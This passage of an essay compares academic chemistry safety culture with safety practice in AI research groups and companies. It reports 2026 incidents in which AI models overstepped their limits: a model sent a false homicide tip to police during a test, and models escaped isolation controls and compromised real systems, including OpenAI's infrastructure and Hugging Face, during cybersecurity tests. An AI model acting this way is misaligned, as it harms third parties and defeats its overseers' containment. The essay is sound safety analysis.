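The National Research Council committee preferred to encourage people to work safely rather than punish them for failing to, believing that rewards were more effective and more collegial. It accepted that enforcement is sometimes necessary, and that the power to fire people helps to keep industrial laboratories safe. To support its preference, the committee drew on general research on organisations, which suggests that people drop behaviour forced on them unless they also come to think differently, and on a workshop on young adults that dealt partly with drinking and drug use. It cited no comparison of laboratories that used rewards with laboratories that used penalties.

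This is a reasonable argument against relying on punishment alone, but the universities where the two main accidents happened had done little to enforce safety rules. UCLA's environmental health and safety (EHS) officer delayed the follow-up to a bad inspection, and Texas Tech's EHS office could not close a laboratory.

Aviation shows that a regulator can protect people who report mistakes without giving up enforcement. The FAA cannot normally use a near-miss report against a pilot, but it can still act on information from other sources. A university could likewise promise never to punish a student for reporting a fire, and still close the laboratory of a PI who refuses to provide flame-resistant coats. The committee allowed for closing laboratories as a last resort, and suggested withholding keys from new researchers until someone had signed off on their safety training. Neither measure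 is among the report's nine recommendations. Recommendation 2 does include a penalty, because a professor whose safety work counts toward promotion can be denied one if that work is poor.

The National Research Council committee's optimism about values is most visible in Conclusion 1, just before its first recommendation. If safety is "an unquestioned core value and operational priority", the committee wrote, then it "will never be traded for research productivity". This is in effect a definition of a core value, though it is worded as a prediction. Suppose a university calls safety a core value and then lets a group rush a dangerous experiment to meet a deadline. Anyone defending the conclusion could reply that safety was not really an unquestioned core value there. No event could prove the claim wrong, so it can't be a finding about how universities behave. To test it, researchers would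 need a way to identify a university's core values without looking at whether it trades safety for productivity.

The word "never" is also too strong for the committee's own position, because the committee acknowledged that research always involves some risk. A university that accepts any risk to gain knowledge is trading some safety for that knowledge. Recommendation 3 is more realistic because it is about what research a university can do safely with its money and staff.

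### What universities adopted

The best-known programme began in 2012, two years before the report, when the University of Minnesota's chemistry and chemical engineering departments joined with Dow Chemical to improve safety in the departments' 59 research laboratories. Each laboratory already had a safety officer who was a graduate student or postdoc, and seven of these officers volunteered to start a team. The officers surveyed attitudes, toured one another's laboratories and visited Dow's research site. They then organised a clean-up week, put up signs about protective equipment, and introduced short "safety moments" at the start of seminars and group meetings. The National Research Council committee called the programme exciting but wrote that "more data are needed" on whether it would last, spread or change the departments in the long term.

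Minnesota's approach spread, and about eight years after it began, Martin and colleagues identified 16 active teams, almost all in chemistry or closely related departments. Dow and ExxonMobil helped to start some of them, partly because both companies wanted recruits who already knew how to work safely. Some teams had annual budgets of $1,000 to $5,000. One university paid a final-year student to run its team, at the same rate as a teaching assistant, which addresses the complaint that safety work takes time away from a thesis. But recruiting members was the most common difficulty, and several teams doubted that they were having much effect. They mostly judged an event by whether it took place and how many people came. The interviews also left out dormant teams, so they give a favourable picture of how well such teams survive.

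Other changes have been modest or mostly limited to documents. In June 2015, the Chemical Safety Board closed a recommendation to Texas Tech after the university updated its chemical safety plan and training, according to the board's *Status Change Summary* (2015). *Resources for improving safety culture training and awareness in the academic laboratory* (2022), published by the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), reports that 29 chemistry departments displayed mission statements prominently on their websites in early 2021, but only those at Minnesota and the University of Pennsylvania mentioned practising chemistry safely. A mission statement is weak evidence of what a department values, but adding a line about safety is one of the easiest ways to act on Recommendation 1.

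The committee also wanted journals to include safety information, but did not formally recommend it. Ménard and Trant cited a study which found that only 8 per cent of 726 chemistry journals required authors to mention safety. The researchers also searched for 11 hazardous compounds, including the one that killed Sangji, and found 107 mentions but only one article that gave a warning. Since 2017, the American Chemical Society has required papers with experiments to describe hazards "as appropriate", which leaves authors and reviewers to decide what is appropriate. Nobody had yet checked whether the requirement changed what authors published.

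### Attitudes, behaviour and injuries

The committee reasoned that a better safety culture would change how people work and so prevent injuries. Ménard and Trant found that researchers had mostly studied attitudes to safety, which were already good. In one small Canadian survey, 88 per cent of laboratory staff said that safety was a high priority where they worked. Schröder and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the researchers they surveyed felt safe in their laboratories.

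Reported behaviour was less reassuring. Only 40 per cent of the Canadian group said they always wore protective equipment. In the Schröder survey, 66 per cent of academics consistently wore lab coats, compared with 87 per cent of researchers in industry. The true figures may be lower, since people know what they are supposed to say. Ménard and Trant found no research on whether people with better attitudes work more safely. In one study of undergraduate training, students' knowledge and attitudes improved but their behaviour did not. In another, students reported on their classmates' behaviour, and everything the researchers tracked improved except phone use. Being watched by classmates may therefore improve behaviour more than a change of attitude does, but studies in this field rarely have control groups.

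Injuries are the most important outcome but the one with the least evidence. Ménard and Trant knew of no university, regulator or professional body that had compiled yearly figures for academic laboratory accidents. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the weekly training that UCLA introduced after Sangji's death reduced injuries there. The only study they found that properly covered accidents at several institutions examined 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, when some students still pipetted chemicals by mouth. Four-fifths of those accidents happened in teaching laboratories.

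Better reporting could even make a successful programme look like a failure. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25 to 38 per cent of laboratory workers had had an accident or injury that nobody reported to their supervisor. If a university persuaded workers to report such incidents, its accident count would rise even if its laboratories became safer.

Serious accidents continued after the report. In 2016, an explosion at the University of Hawaii badly injured a researcher, Thea Ekins-Coward. In 2019, state auditors criticised laboratory safety at the University of Utah. Martin and colleagues thought many other state universities could recognise the same faults in their own inspections.

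However, such cases can't show whether the risk is rising or falling, because serious accidents are rare in any one place. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), points out that some universities may never have one, and so have little reason to review what they do. Suppose a department averages one serious accident every 20 years, and that accidents happen independently. Even if it changes nothing, it has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years without one, and halving its risk would raise that chance only to about 78 per cent. It would take records from hundreds of departments to reveal an improvement of that size.

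## How far does the case carry over to AI research groups?

The National Research Council committee thought its argument applied well beyond chemistry. It wrote that hazards may differ between research units but "the organizational and system processes remain the same", so other parts of a university could use many of the recommendations. It thought laboratories outside universities could benefit too. The committee cited no study of another field in this passage.

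The committee's case extends easily to biology. *Developing a culture of safety in biomedical research training* (2020) points out that serious accidents happen in every kind of research laboratory, and that investigators found poor training or oversight behind almost every major accident. But an AI group works on computers, without the reagents, benches and risk of burns that a biology laboratory still has, so only the organisational half of the committee's case could apply to it.

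### Borrowing from reactors and airliners

No published work seems to apply "Safe Science" to AI. Writers on safety culture in AI have mostly borrowed from nuclear power and aviation. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, suggests that developers could be required to give evidence of their safety culture, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews at nuclear facilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends aviation's "just culture", which balances safety against accountability. It also notes that Boeing's culture led to unsafe designs in an industry known for its safety.

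These works differ on what culture can do. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a strong safety culture as one in which everyone takes "personal responsibility for safety". Silbey distrusted that emphasis, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats her warning to AI developers that they can't install a culture the way they would install an operating system. On this view, culture can make it legitimate for a junior person to overrule a senior one, but somebody still has to make the decision to overrule.

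Few people have checked how safely AI organisations operate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of organisational safety "are not common".

University chemistry may be a better match for AI research than running a reactor or an airline is, because reactor crews and pilots mostly repeat known operations, while researchers try things nobody has done. This is only an analogy, and it fits some parts of the committee's case better than others.

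### University AI groups

The committee's account of careers applies almost unchanged to university AI groups. There too, the PI competes to win grants and publish papers, and students depend on the PI. The students may be as reluctant as chemists to tell a supervisor that an experiment looks risky, though this is inferred from how the groups are organised, not from a survey.

The EHS office is a worse fit. Its inspectors know about solvents and fume hoods, and have little reason to visit a room of computers. Universities also have ethics boards for research on human subjects, but a student who runs an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) on the open web may not think of the people behind the websites as subjects. Texas Tech's funder left a similar gap in the oversight of explosives research.

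A PI could apply Recommendation 8 to an AI research group with little extra work. Before a run, someone would write down what the AI agent can access, the worst thing it could do with that access, and who would notice. The group could also send these notes to a colleague outside it, since nobody else at the university is likely to review them.

University groups can rarely afford to train the largest models, so the worst accidents are probably more likely to happen at companies. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 came from companies and a government institute, although that may partly reflect which organizations searched their records and published what they found.

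### AI companies

Unlike PIs, researchers at an AI company answer to a boss, and the company can act quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, a power Texas Tech's EHS office did not have.

But managers can also use their authority to hurry people, as BP's did before the Texas City explosion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Safety advice reaches top management much more directly this way than it would from an EHS office under a vice president for finance. However, top management is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so it has the conflict of interest that the NRC committee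 saw in a PI.

Companies race to release products much as academics race to publish. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which tests a hazard analysis method on AI products, includes a hypothetical worked example in which a safety filter turns out badly because an analyst had too little time before launch. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is better evidence. It calls for collective action and government measures that "shift incentives" so that safety can keep pace with capabilities. The company would have little reason to propose this if competition already rewarded caution.

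David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to a Digital Market Reports story that month. Neither statement establishes what the rest of the staff think. An independent staff survey would be more informative.

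AI researchers at companies depend on their employer for pay, but they are in demand and don't lose a degree by leaving, so the power differential should be smaller than it is for a fifth-year PhD student. People also withhold information for reasons other than fear. In the interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share details with a safety team they considered not "technical enough". Chemists' annoyance with EHS officers may have a similar cause.

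Review before scaling up carries over best. A developer who assumes that a more capable model will behave like the last one makes the same inference the Texas Tech students made about their solvent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

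By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This goes further than Recommendation 8 did for chemists. Its value depends on whether reviewers can and do refuse to let a model advance. A consultant interviewed for the 2022 study complained that some organisations conduct hazard analyses mainly to placate newer staff.

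Outsiders could check an AI company's models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including the evaluation group METR, that would do this from inside the company in a pilot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

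### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. The test required the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

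Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, so by the company's account the model broke no explicit rule about them. This looks like the compliance problem that the committee described, because the list covered specific dangers that its writer had thought of. A hazard analysis would have started from the fact that the pages were random and the model could act on them, which meant that some of its actions would reach real people. That reasoning leads to using a copy of the web, or to blocking the model from sending anything, and neither safeguard requires anyone to foresee a specific case such as a murder tip line.

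Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October according to news reports, or 8 October according to Anthropic. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Nonpunitive reporting, the committee's main remedy for missing information, would not have shortened that part, because no employee had anything to report. Anthropic needed to search its records sooner. The remaining nine or ten days are easier to compare with a university's delay in reporting an accident, though Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

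Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. This makes the incident close to a near miss, but Anthropic can't take credit for the outcome, because the safeguard that worked was the website's.

Anthropic published the police case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions on data. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, but thought Claude was probably just producing example content in the police case.

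Anthropic's response follows the order that safety engineers prefer. It removed the hazard by cutting live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. These are promising, but a test on known cases can't show how well they will handle new ones. The company is also changing how it trains its models. Training ranks lower in the order, as warning labels do, and Anthropic acknowledged that it isn't yet sufficient on its own.

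### Earlier incidents

Anthropic already had reason to examine how it connected its tests to the internet. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. This is a clear example of a latent failure, because a configuration mistake gave the models internet access when their instructions described a simulation without it.

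Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own search before the reviewers reported anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Such transcripts are far better records than a chemist's notebooks. Texas Tech's notebooks had no dates, whereas an AI company can search months of past activity for a danger it has only just recognised.

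The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up to study AI risk, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Commercial competition can't be the whole explanation if a public body made a similar mistake.

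In an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, and Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October. One involved a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age.

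These disclosures are the closest thing AI has to the shared incident reports the committee wanted for chemistry, but they are incomplete. In May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, Bot Mutiny reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had used a software flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. Companies that disclose incidents also attract criticism that silent companies avoid, which is the disincentive the committee worried about in Finding 12. Companies shouldn't be spared criticism when their models affect other people, but outside checks would at least reduce the advantage of staying silent.

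### Rules on risk culture and incidents

The European Union has gone further than American universities in writing safety culture into its rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives against excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns. Much of this resembles "Safe Science". The surveys share a weakness seen in chemistry, where good attitudes were a poor guide to behaviour.

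The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from 2 days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents mainly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so the Philadelphia tip probably wouldn't qualify.

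Both sets of deadlines start when the company learns of the problem, so they would not have affected the first 72 days in Philadelphia. A company that rarely searches its records could meet every deadline and report very little. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's incident plan relies on automated monitoring and user feedback as well as employees who raise an alarm. Rules about how often and how widely companies must monitor would help more than shorter deadlines.

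SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team may have to rely on general employment law, and a contractor or a student in a university group is in an even weaker position.

### Where the comparison fails

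Sangji and the Texas Tech student were the people most at risk from their own experiments, whereas nobody at Anthropic was in danger from a false murder tip. AI researchers therefore have less of the self-interest that might make a chemist careful, and the people at risk don't attend group meetings or know that an experiment is under way. This leaves less reason to hope, as the committee did, that researchers will come to value safety by being involved in it. Changing incentives and establishing Silbey's countervailing power matter more for AI groups, because outsiders need someone independent to act for them.

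Chemists also have catalogues of known hazards and bulletins like the manufacturer's on the reagent that burned Sangji. No supplier can provide such a bulletin for a model that nobody has trained before. The committee's warning against mere compliance therefore applies more strongly to AI, because written rules will always lag behind the hazards. But the committee's remedy, hazard analysis, is less effective there because it can only cover dangers that somebody thinks of. Dimethylmercury went through Wetterhahn's gloves even though chemists had a century of experience to draw on, and AI developers have much less.

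Unlike laboratory equipment, an AI agent chooses its own next steps. A chemist can check a written procedure line by line, but a developer who gives an agent a goal may not know which steps it will take. Goggles and refresher courses have no obvious counterpart for software, although developers can train the model itself. This difference weakens the parts of "Safe Science" about individual behaviour but strengthens the argument about latent failures, since people still decide what the agent can reach, who watches it and how quickly they can stop it.

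Finally, laboratories produce plenty of cuts and small burns, which can warn people before something worse happens. The 2026 incidents similarly warned AI companies about agents that overstep their instructions. A rarer catastrophe might have a different cause, with no smaller incidents of the same kind before it. *Affirmative safety* argues that risks from advanced AI might arise suddenly, and BP's injury rates were improving before the Texas City explosion and gave no warning of it. This is a reason to rely less on near misses, however well companies report them, and more on review before scaling up, which a developer can do before any incident has happened.
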